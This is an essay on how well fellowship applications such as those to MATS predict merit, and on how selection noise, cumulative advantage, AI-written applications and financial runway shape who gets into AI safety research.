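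The best evidence that people can predict large differences comes from science. Past citations predict future citations and awards in several disciplines, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. But a predictor can correlate well with success even when predicted performance differs little between people. Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predicted performance is moderately to extremely heavy-tailed in complex work whose results can spread widely. They call this debatable, and the review made them slightly less confident of it. In his summary for 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd writes that differences in performance can be very important, but people often oversell them.

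### What applications predicted at MATS

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, from the MATS fellowship, compares applications with mentors' later ratings in the three cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS averaged these ratings and tried to predict the average from a coding test, education and counts of the skills in each application. For the second and third cohorts, it also had reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

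Any set of predictors will explain some variance in a small sample by chance. MATS's description suggests five predictors in cohort 7 and nine in cohorts 8 and 9. If so, we can calculate how much variance that many useless predictors would explain on average, and adjust for it.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from useless predictors | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 7.7% | 8.9% | about 0% |
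| 8 | 67 | 33.9% | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| 9 | 55 | 26.4% | 16.7% | 11.7% |

The applications from cohort 7 predicted no more than chance could explain. Those from cohorts 8 and 9 probably predicted more than that, but less than the unadjusted figures suggest. The analysis also puts the variance explained at under 25%, but its own figures are at least 25% in two of the three cohorts. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* gives smaller samples for cohorts 7 and 8 (37 and 58 fellows), and with these, chance could explain even more of the results.

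Reviewers' scores explained more of the variation in fellows' ratings than an automated count of skills did. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used a language model to sort the experience in old applications into "familiar", "applied" and "expert". The three counts explained 4.7% of the variance in ratings among 86 fellows and 6.4% among 59, hardly more than three unrelated variables would by chance. The reviewers' four scores explained 16.1% and 18.3%. MATS cautions that this isn't a fair test of its 2026 system, which also graded applicants on their research and technical skills.

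Publication record was the most consistent predictor, helping to predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows later published, though MATS had reviewers' scores for it in only two cohorts. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, it was the strongest single predictor in both cohorts. This is partly because people who have published before tend to publish again. A first paper often depends on having a supervisor, a laboratory or free time, so the record reflects opportunity as well as quality.

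### The coding test

Applicants to the same three cohorts took a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the scores predicted admission. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For example, if two successful applicants scored 80 and 60 and three unsuccessful ones scored 70, 50 and 40, the successful applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

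MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares how well the test predicted admission with how well it predicted mentors' ratings.

| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The test predicted who got in reasonably well, but it did not predict who did well afterwards. Averaged over the 198 fellows, the correlation between test scores and later ratings is about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.05. The link with admission is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers could see the scores when they chose. If they took the scores into account, the scores would predict admission whether or not they predicted good research.

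MATS recommends dropping the test from its scoring or giving it less weight. In summer 2026, MATS used a different version. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that version's AUC as 0.61 for predicting whether a mentor ranked an applicant, among 676 people who had reached stage 3. Ratings for that cohort weren't available yet.

### Ratings are opinions too

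All of this assumes that mentors' ratings accurately measure a fellow's merit, which here means the quality of their work during the programme. But the ratings are also judgements, often made by the mentor who chose the fellow and wants the project to succeed.

The four ratings largely rose and fell together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis to find the single combination of ratings that captures the most variation. In four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows, that combination captured 60–69% of the variation, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5 between pairs of ratings. It would have captured about 25% if the ratings were unrelated.

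MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression colours every specific judgement. A mentor who likes a fellow's code may also rate them highly for knowledge of AI safety. But the abilities may actually be correlated, since people who know the field well probably choose better experiments. Having two mentors rate each fellow independently would help separate these explanations. If one mentor's ratings for code predicted the other's ratings for knowledge, the first mentor's overall impressions couldn't fully explain the correlation.

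Inconsistent ratings also limit how well any application could predict them. If two mentors' independent ratings of the same fellows correlated at only 0.5, even perfect knowledge of the fellows' quality would explain only half the variance in one mentor's ratings. An application that explained a quarter of the variance would then be explaining half of what was possible.

Ratings also can't easily show whether selection is improving. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* finds average ratings of 7.2–7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts, including the first cohort with some central review. If mentors rate fellows relative to others they have worked with recently, the average could stay the same even if the fellows got much better.

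Some of what matters most may not be visible during a fellowship. Overcoming Bias' *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths* argues that more important tasks are often harder to judge. A mentor can see within weeks whether a fellow's code works, but may need years to find out whether the fellow chose a problem worth solving.

### What the missing applicants would show

Nobody rated the applicants whom MATS turned away. The fellows are more alike than the applicants were, and a correlation usually weakens when people vary less on the predictor. Statisticians call this range restriction and can correct for it under some assumptions.

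Suppose that application scores and mentors' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 among fellows. If we measure both in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, each extra point of score goes with 0.3 extra points of rating. The score explains 0.3² = 0.09 of the variance in ratings, and everything else accounts for the other 0.91. Now suppose that scores have twice the spread among all applicants as among fellows, while a point of score still goes with 0.3 points of rating and everything else varies as before. Doubling the spread quadruples the variance that the score explains, from 0.09 to 0.36. The total variance is now 0.36 + 0.91 = 1.27, so the score explains 0.36 ÷ 1.27 = 28% of it instead of 9%. The correlation among all applicants is the square root of that share, or 0.53.

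In general, if r is the correlation among the people selected and u is the spread among all applicants divided by the spread among those selected:

correlation among all applicants = u × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

A ratio of 2 is not extreme, since the ratio is about 2.4 when scores follow a bell curve and a programme takes the top 10%. A ratio of 2 would raise the adjusted figure from 23.5% to about 55% for cohort 8, and from 11.7% to about 35% for cohort 9. These are only illustrations, because the real ratio is unknown and MATS did not select on a single score. Still, applications very probably predict merit better across the whole pool than among the fellows.

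The correction also magnifies uncertainty. MATS's stage 2 score had a correlation of 0.046 with a take-home test from a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* uses the test as an outside check because the test's designers worked independently of MATS's criteria. With a ratio of 2, the correlation would rise to about 0.09, but the interval would stretch from about −0.33 to 0.48, so the score could still be useless or quite good.

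The formula also fails when selectors trade one strength against another. Suppose coding and research judgement matter equally, and a programme admits people whose two marks add up to at least 14. Someone with 10 for coding and 4 for judgement just gets in, as does someone with 5 and 9. Both will do equally well, so among people at the cutoff the coding mark predicts nothing, even though it measures half of what makes a good fellow. Something similar may have happened at MATS, where fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). We would expect this if some weak coders got in because they were highly committed. The coding test may therefore be more useful for screening the whole applicant pool than the fellows' ratings suggest.

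MATS measured how well the stage 2 score in its 2026 empirical track predicted whether a mentor would rank an applicant. The AUC was 0.82 among all applicants but 0.68 among those who reached stage 3. Part of the drop is automatic, because most people with low scores never reached a mentor who could rank them.

It would be better to follow everyone, including those who were turned down. One reply to Daniel and Todd describes a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. Many inventors went ahead despite a bad rating, so their results are known too. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. Bad ratings may have contributed to some failures by putting off investors, but a gap that wide suggests the raters could at least recognise poor prospects. MATS similarly hopes to identify applicants who are unlikely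 to succeed, but regards fine distinctions within the top fifth as largely guesswork.

### When AI writes the application

A polished application or a published paper used to be good evidence of ability because it took skill and effort to produce, but AI has made it weaker evidence. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) reports that by August 2026, papers produced almost entirely by AI and comparable to those at major conferences were becoming more frequent in theoretical computer science. Lemire (2026) writes in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks.

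*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-up investing, uses a model to show that AI help with applications can increase or reduce selectors' mistakes, depending on whether it improves experts' or non-experts' applications more. If it mostly helps weaker applicants, applications become more alike and harder to rank. *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* (Saunders, 2026) describes an experiment on story writing that found this pattern. Ideas from AI brought the least creative writers up to the level of the most creative, whose stories did not improve.

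MATS had the same problem with a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* shows that the 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2, while the 55 in the top category averaged 64.4. The flag made a great difference, since mentors ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55. An applicant who misused AI without being caught would have looked like one of the best.

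Anthropic let applicants for performance engineering jobs use AI on its take-home test, since they would use it at work, but had to redesign the test repeatedly. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, matched the best candidates within the two-hour limit. Anthropic then replaced the test with programming puzzles of a kind rare in Claude's training data, which were harder to hand over to AI but less like the job.

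Employers who trust applications less may rely more on experience. Itai Ashlagi, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues at Stanford and Cornell modelled this in a September 2026 draft, which 冷眸 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？*. In their model, newcomers who would suit the job lose most.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 60% of experienced applicants and 30% of newcomers suit a job, and an employer interviews anyone with at least a 50% chance of suiting it. Before AI, 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people wrote a convincing application. A newcomer who wrote one had a 63% chance of suiting the job, so they got an interview. With AI, 95% of suitable people and 90% of unsuitable people write one. The newcomer's chance falls to 31%, too low for an interview, while an experienced applicant's falls from 86% to 61%, which is still high enough. Ashlagi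 and colleagues suggest adding a cheap test before the expensive interview, which could give some of these newcomers a chance again. Their model doesn't estimate how many people this affects in practice.

Academics are looking for other evidence too. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, explains that theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so a paper never showed who contributed most. Statements about AI use could help, but candidates will word them carefully once committees judge people by them. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. Fortnow also asks whether committees are rewarding access to more expensive AI models, in which case a better paper might partly reflect a bigger budget.

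A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 or later and test how well the candidate understands them. Committees could still consider any number of earlier works. This exemption makes sense if older papers are better evidence of ability, but it favours people who were already publishing before that date.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made similar changes for 2027. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) lists a limit of five submissions per author and a 20–30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers will also see the authors' names, which STOC had hidden since 2023. The post supports much of this but raises concerns that the limit could hurt students whose supervisors submit many papers and that the videos could disadvantage non-native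 English speakers. The AI conference AAAI limits authors to ten submissions for 2027 but exempts its alignment track, so the limit won't reduce the number of AI safety papers there.

Frank Calegari, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, thinks hiring will have to rely more on conversation. He believes 30 minutes face to face is enough to tell someone with a clear vision for their research from someone who mass-produces poor results, according to ITHome's *芝加哥大学教授：AI 时代数学人才招聘将更看重研究愿景与表达能力*. A conversation makes it harder to pass off AI's work as one's own. But it also rewards confidence and fluency, and people who have practice talking to professors will find it easier than equally able people who don't.

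## Luck: chance in selection and in the growth of reputations

Even a selector who knows exactly what merit means will misjudge some applicants, and chance partly determines which ones. Chance also affects people long before they apply for anything and long after they get a decision.

### Kinds of luck

Leila was lucky in how she was judged, because her borderline application went to a generous mentor. The main source of this kind of luck is selection noise, which is variation in a gatekeeper's verdicts on the same candidate for reasons unrelated to the candidate.

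People can also be lucky in their timing or topic. Imagine that Priya and Sam started doctorates in 2019, Priya on language models and Sam on robot hands. A few years later, AI safety employers all wanted people like Priya. If she chose language models because she foresaw this demand, her success partly reflects good judgement, which is part of merit. It was luck if she chose them because a supervisor in that field had a free desk, and you couldn't tell from her CV which reason she had.

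Luck in whom one meets is just as hard to isolate. A researcher who gets a grant after happening to sit next to a grantmaker on a train was lucky. If they met at an invitation-only workshop instead, the grant also resulted partly from whatever got the researcher invited.

Being born to rich parents or in a rich country is also luck in the everyday sense, but it is more useful to count it as social privilege, because it lasts and needs different remedies. An applicant who gets a strict reviewer this year may get a generous one next year, but will have the same family background both times. A funder can reduce selection noise by adding reviewers, but that won't help someone who couldn't afford to apply.

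Luck egalitarians, who think it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck they could not have avoided, would object. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from brute luck, which is how unchosen risks turn out. Someone who leaves a job to apply for fellowships has arguably taken a gamble, so a strict reader might count a rejection as bad option luck. Being born poor is brute luck, and luck egalitarians see it as the clearest injustice. Many would say the same of inborn talent.

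This objection is about what people are owed, and it is compatible with measuring the causes separately. Other egalitarians would draw the moral line elsewhere. Elizabeth Anderson, a prominent critic of luck egalitarianism, argues that the aim of equality is to end oppression and let people relate as equals, not to compensate them for misfortune. On her view, a field that shuts out whole groups has a more serious problem than one that misjudges some applications at random.

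### How many of the best get in

A simple calculation shows how much an imperfect score leaves to luck. Suppose MATS had made its 126 offers to the highest scorers among its 2,203 applicants, and the score had a correlation of 0.5 with merit, meaning expected contribution. How many of the 126 applicants with the most merit would receive offers?

We can measure score and merit in standard deviations from the average and assume that they jointly follow a bell curve. The top 126 are 5.72% of the applicants, and the top 5.72% starts 1.58 standard deviations above the average. An applicant therefore needs a score above 1.58 to get an offer, and merit above 1.58 to be among the 126 applicants with the most merit.

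With a correlation of 0.5, a person's expected merit is half their score, and actual merit varies around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87. An applicant who scores 2.0 has an expected merit of 1.0. To be in the true top 126, they have to beat that expectation by 0.58, or about 0.67 of a standard deviation, and the chance of that is 25%. The chance is 18% for someone right at the cutoff and 46% for someone who scores 3.0. Averaging over everyone above the cutoff gives:

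share = P(score and merit both above 1.58) ÷ P(score above 1.58) = 0.0147 ÷ 0.0572 = 26%

So about 32 of the best 126 applicants get in, and 94 do not.

| Correlation between score and merit | Share of the true top 126 who get in | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 41% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 82 |
| 1 | 100% | 126 |

Even a correlation of 0.9, far better than anything in the MATS data, would miss more than a third of them.

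Taylor and Russell (1939) made charts of this kind of calculation for employers, and *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the general formula. In one of their examples, half of the current employees count as successful. If the employer hires the top tenth of applicants on a test that has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, 84% of the new employees will succeed. This looks much more encouraging than the MATS example, even though the test is no better, because the standard for success is lower.

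The fellowship may not mind missing most of the top 126. With a correlation of 0.5, about 87% of the people it admits are better than the average applicant. Their average merit is 1.0 standard deviation above that of all applicants, compared with 2.0 under perfect selection. The misses matter much more to the 94 excellent applicants who were turned away. They can't tell from a rejection whether they were in the top 126.

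Nobody knows the real correlation at MATS, or how much noise the mentors added to the score. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mentors in the empirical track ranked 28.7% of the applicants whose scores were in the top fifth and 8.4% of those in the next fifth. Mentors therefore left most high scorers unranked, partly because places were scarce and mentors wanted different things. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* gives two reasons why a stream's ranking might differ from the score: the mentors noticed something the score had missed, or they were ranking on noise. To find out which, MATS could give the same applicants to a second set of mentors with the same research agenda and see whether the two sets agreed.

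### The same paper before two committees

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has tried this twice with papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs and described it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They split the reviewers randomly, but split the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both committees had enough expertise. Authors replied to each set of reviews separately.

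The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). They again duplicated 10% of submissions, this time out of 9,122, and made a new split of reviewers for each paper. The committees didn't know which papers had a duplicate.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
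| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but in both years another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

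Many of the disagreements were close calls. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16.0% if we count the committees as agreeing whenever an area chair had marked a decision as one that could be moved up or down, and that change would have made the two decisions match. But for 24 papers, every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject.

The 2021 committees agreed least on the highest honours. They picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight", but only three papers were on both lists, barely more than chance would produce. Making the conference more selective would therefore probably make it less consistent. The same may be true of AI safety fellowships, which accept about one applicant in 20, compared with about one paper in four at NeurIPS, although interviews and work tests may give mentors better information than reviewers have.

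In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS found 50 papers whose authors had replied only to reviews of the copy with the higher score, which may have raised the disagreement rate. But the total of 882 includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) calculates a disagreement rate of 26.6%.

### What reviewers disagree about

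Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers of a paper saw, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, about half of the remaining variance came from shared quality and about half from personal opinion.

They regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores, but an even split between shared judgement and personal opinion should have produced a higher correlation. It would be 0.5 between two single reviewers but about 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three independent reviewers, because personal opinions partly cancel out. The correlation may have been lower because reviewers within a committee influenced each other. Huang raises this problem with scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, where reviewers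 see one another's opinions before the scores are final, and the resulting agreement looks like shared insight into the paper.

In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) instead worked backwards from the 0.55. Their figures imply that only about 29% of the variance in a single review reflects quality that other reviewers would also see. They then simulated a conference that accepts 24.5% of papers after three reviews each.

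| True rank of the paper | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 98% |
| Between the top 3% and 10% | 74% |
| Between the top 10% and 25% | 51% |
| Bottom half | 5% |

In this simulation, excellent papers almost always get in and poor ones rarely do, but whether the papers in between get in depends a lot on luck. Eight reviews per paper would raise the 74% to 90%, but would take nearly three times as many hours. "Quality" in the model means whatever reviewers' judgements have in common, so a prejudice shared by all reviewers would count as quality.

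Citations are a rough check on reviewers' judgment. Seven years after the 2014 conference, the scores of 414 accepted papers had almost no correlation with their citation counts (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The low correlation among accepted papers is probably due in part to their narrow range of scores, which were all fairly high.

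### Newer estimates

As of October 2026, the two NeurIPS experiments were the only direct measurements of this kind, according to Huang. NeurIPS has another reviewing experiment in 2026, but it compares ways for reviewers to use a language model.

Huang estimated the noise indirectly, from 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang used the spread of each paper's scores to simulate a second committee. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend while submissions grew 24-fold. These figures may be too low, because when Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% and the actual figure was 26.6%.

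Other data also suggest a lot of noise in peer review. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares independent reviewers' preferences between pairs of papers at 46 conferences. The reviewers agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained AI models to predict decisions from anonymised papers. Their best model was right 68% of the time on a set of ICLR papers, half accepted and half rejected, but it did little better than chance on papers with middling reviews. They roughly estimate that noise in committees' decisions would limit even a perfect predictor to about 80% accuracy.

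AI reviewers could reduce the noise in selection, but they might not judge papers more accurately. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models agreed with each other more than the NeurIPS committees did. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would also agree with each other if both wrongly judged papers by their number of references.

Consistent errors can hurt an applicant more than random ones. If four fellowships decide independently and an applicant has a 20% chance at each, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%, and savings can pay for more attempts. If all four used the same model to screen applications and its scores for this applicant were too low, the other three attempts would help little.

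### How success leads to more success

Selection noise matters beyond the decision itself because an accepted paper or a grant also affects what happens next. Early success can make later success more likely, whatever the merit, a process called cumulative advantage. Drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, the sociologist Robert Merton described one form of it in 1968. When a famous and an unknown scientist work together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one tends to get most of the credit. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more.

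Cumulative advantage can produce large differences between equals. Suppose two equally good newsletters start with one reader each. New readers arrive one at a time, and each picks a newsletter at random, with probability proportional to its current number of readers. In the long run, every split of the audience is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one newsletter ends up with at least three quarters of the readers. If each new reader chose by tossing a coin instead, both newsletters would end up with close to half.

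Real readers also care about quality. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment in 2006. Its 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands on a website and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this larger group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

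The choices of people who saw no download counts measured each song's appeal. When people saw the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the website also listed the songs in order of downloads. One song ranked 26th by appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

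LessWrong has both of these features, since readers can see a post's karma and votes affect which posts they come across. Early votes could therefore affect how popular a post becomes there too. The effect might be smaller than in Music Lab, because readers can check a technical argument. It might also be larger, because reading a long post takes more time than listening to a song, so people rely more on others' opinions when choosing what to read.

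### References suggested by AI

Success also attracts more success in citations, and language models may add to the effect. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, took 166 machine-learning papers with 3,066 references in total. They gave GPT-4 the opening of each paper with the citations anonymised, and asked it to suggest a reference for each anonymised citation without access to search.

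About 65% of the papers the model suggested existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the references the authors had chosen. The gap was 1,257 when Algaba and colleagues compared each real suggestion only with the reference it was meant to replace. It remained after they accounted for year, venue, title length and number of authors, and they found similar results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

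The method probably exaggerates the gap. Invented papers have no citations to count, and a model is more likely to reproduce a famous paper's details correctly, so famous papers are overrepresented among the suggestions that turn out to be real. These models are old, and an AI system that searches the literature might behave differently. But if researchers accept such suggestions without looking further, well-known papers will gain citations because they are well known, and an equally useful paper by a newcomer will be harder to find.

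### Narrow winners and near misses

It is hard to prove that one success causes the next, because people who win early may have been better to begin with. The research group Timaeus may have grown later because of its small first grant, or its early funders may have recognised a group that would have done well anyway.

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff in a Dutch grant programme for recent PhDs. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, so on average they should have been about equally good. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000.

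Bol and colleagues found no sign that the winners did better later because of what they had achieved with the first grant. Winning itself seems to have given them an advantage. The losers also contributed to the gap by applying for further grants less often, perhaps because some of them took a nearly random decision as a verdict on their ability. Beygelzimer and colleagues advise authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection, and the Dutch results suggest that discouragement can put people further behind.

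A study of American scientists seems to show the opposite. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) compared 561 early-career scientists who had narrowly won a major grant from the National Institutes of Health with 623 who had narrowly missed one. Over the next ten years, the near-missers who persisted published about as many papers as the winners, and their papers had more impact. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

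But applicants with a near miss also had a more than 10% chance of disappearing from the funding system for good. If those who left were the weakest, the group's average would rise even if nobody improved. In a normal distribution, removing the bottom 10% raises the average by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues tested whether dropout explained the difference by removing the narrow winners with the weakest later records until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-missers who persisted still did better, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole difference. They may have worked harder or switched to better projects. But the result covers only people who stayed, and some of those who left might have produced excellent work, so a funder can't conclude that rejection is good for people.

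The two studies are compatible because they measured different outcomes. An early win can lead to more funding, while an early loss leads some people to do better research. Funders who rely on past grants to choose whom to support will therefore favour the narrow winners over people whose later work is at least as good.

### A simulation in which luck wins

Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, simulated the 40-year careers of 1,000 people. Talent followed a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone started with 10 units of "capital", which stands for success, and 500 lucky and unlucky events moved around at random. A lucky event doubled the capital of anyone it reached with a probability equal to their talent, while an unlucky event always halved it.

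In a typical run, the 20 most successful people ended with 44% of the capital. The richest person, whose talent of 0.61 was almost exactly average, ended with 2,560 units. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with 0.625 units. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that the most talented people almost never reach the greatest success, and that moderately talented but luckier people overtake them.

The rules make this result very likely. People met an average of only 1.35 lucky events in 40 years. Raising someone's talent from 0.6 to 0.7 would therefore add an average of 0.135 doublings, or about 10% more capital, while one extra unlucky event would halve their capital. By a rough calculation from these averages, differences in talent explain less than 1% of the variance in success, measured in doublings. Talent would count for more if the rules let talented people create opportunities, avoid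 bad luck or learn from experience. Because everyone starts with the same capital, the simulation can't show how luck compares with privilege.

One part of the argument depends less on these choices. A person with a talent of 0.8 is ten times as likely as someone with 0.6 to turn eight lucky events into eight doublings (0.8⁸ = 0.168, compared with 0.6⁸ = 0.017). But people within 0.05 of the average outnumber those above 0.8 by about 17 to one, so the biggest winner will often be someone of ordinary talent who was extremely lucky. Selectors should remember this when an applicant has one spectacular success, though the simulation can't show how often it happens in real careers.

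Talent matters more in a different simulation. *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success* (2020) uses a dice game in which better strategies represent greater talent. Winners still tended to have better dice than their opponents, but players with good strategies needed less luck to win. Strategy also affected how often players had to depend on the dice.

### Stable ability, random timing

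Pluchino and colleagues also rely on real-world evidence, some of which is weaker than they suggest. They overstate the Music Lab result when they say it showed no correlation between a song's success and its quality. They also cite the finding by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) that scientists can publish their biggest hit at any point in their careers, but Sinatra's own model allows ability a large role.

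Sinatra and colleagues studied the careers of 2,887 physicists, among other scientists. If we put a scientist's papers in order, the most cited one is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. People often have their biggest hit when they are young, but mainly because that is when they publish the most. To explain the pattern, Sinatra and colleagues proposed a simple model:

citations of a paper = Q × p

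Q is specific to each scientist and stays the same throughout their career. The other factor, p, is the luck of each paper, and all scientists draw it from the same distribution.

Suppose Ana has a Q of 6 and Ben a Q of 2. If Ana draws a p of 10 for her next paper and Ben draws 50, she will get 60 citations and he will get 100, even though her papers get three times as many citations as his on average. A selector who judged them by a single paper, or by their biggest hit, could easily prefer Ben. Over 50 papers, most of the luck would cancel out, but fellowship applicants have often published one paper or none, so their citation counts mostly reflect luck.

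The random timing of hits therefore doesn't show that scientists are equally able. But Q doesn't measure only ability, because Sinatra and colleagues estimate it from citations. A famous university, a large laboratory or well-known co-authors can bring extra readers to every paper a scientist writes. Unlike the luck of individual papers, that advantage doesn't average out over a career, so it raises Q just as greater ability would.

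## Social privilege and financial runway

Social privilege, meaning unearned advantages such as family money or nationality, lasts from one application to the next, unlike luck in selection. It is also harder than luck to separate from earned advantage, because privilege and earned advantage often contribute to the same outcome. An engineer might save $20,000 from her salary while a colleague on the same salary saves nothing because he is repaying student loans. If her parents paid her fees, part of her savings is due to privilege even though she earned the money, and the size of that part can't be worked out from the amount she saved.

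A rough test of whether an advantage comes from privilege is whether someone from a poorer family or another country could have got it by doing the same things. For the engineer, the answer is yes for her work but no for the fees. Money is the easiest kind of privilege to measure, though not the only kind.

### How long the money lasts

Financial runway is the number of months a person can live without adequate pay while trying to enter or stay in the field:

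runway = savings ÷ (monthly costs − monthly income)

Suppose Marta has $20,000, spends $3,000 a month and earns $1,000 a month from a part-time job. Her savings shrink by $2,000 a month, so her runway is ten months.

Modest help from family can lengthen a person's runway a lot. If living with her parents cuts Marta's costs by $1,000 a month, her runway doubles to 20 months, as if they had given her another $20,000. Without that help, a loan repayment of $500 a month would cut her runway from 10 months to eight. If a partner's income covers the whole gap, she can go on indefinitely. Two applicants with the same savings can therefore have very different amounts of time.

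Waiting for a decision uses up some of that time. For the MATS round that starts on 19 January 2027, applications closed on 6 September and offers were due in early to mid-November, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Marta would spend about $8,900 between the deadline and the first day. If she gets in, gives up her job and still has costs of $3,000 a month, she will have about $22,300 before tax when the programme ends in April, including the $19,200 stipend. If she doesn't get in, she will have about $5,800 by then. Selection noise can therefore determine which of two equally able people with equal savings can afford to keep trying.

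### Three attempts or eight

A longer runway allows more attempts. If each application has a 6% chance, about the rate at MATS in summer 2026, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.94³ = 17% for three attempts

1 − 0.94⁸ = 39% for eight attempts

So someone who can afford eight attempts would be more than twice as likely to get in as an equally good applicant who can afford three. But this assumes that everyone has the same 6% chance on each attempt and that one result doesn't help predict the next.

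Real applicants differ in their chances of getting in. If one in ten has a 42% chance each time and the rest have 2%, the average is still 6%, but extra attempts add less for the group as a whole because most of the strong applicants get in early and most of the others keep failing. But people may also improve with practice. In the last row of the table, everyone starts at 6% and gains one percentage point with each attempt.

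| Assumption | Three attempts | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 6% chance each time | 17% | 39% |
| One in ten has a 42% chance, the rest 2% | 13% | 23% |
| The chance rises from 6% by one point per attempt | 20% | 55% |

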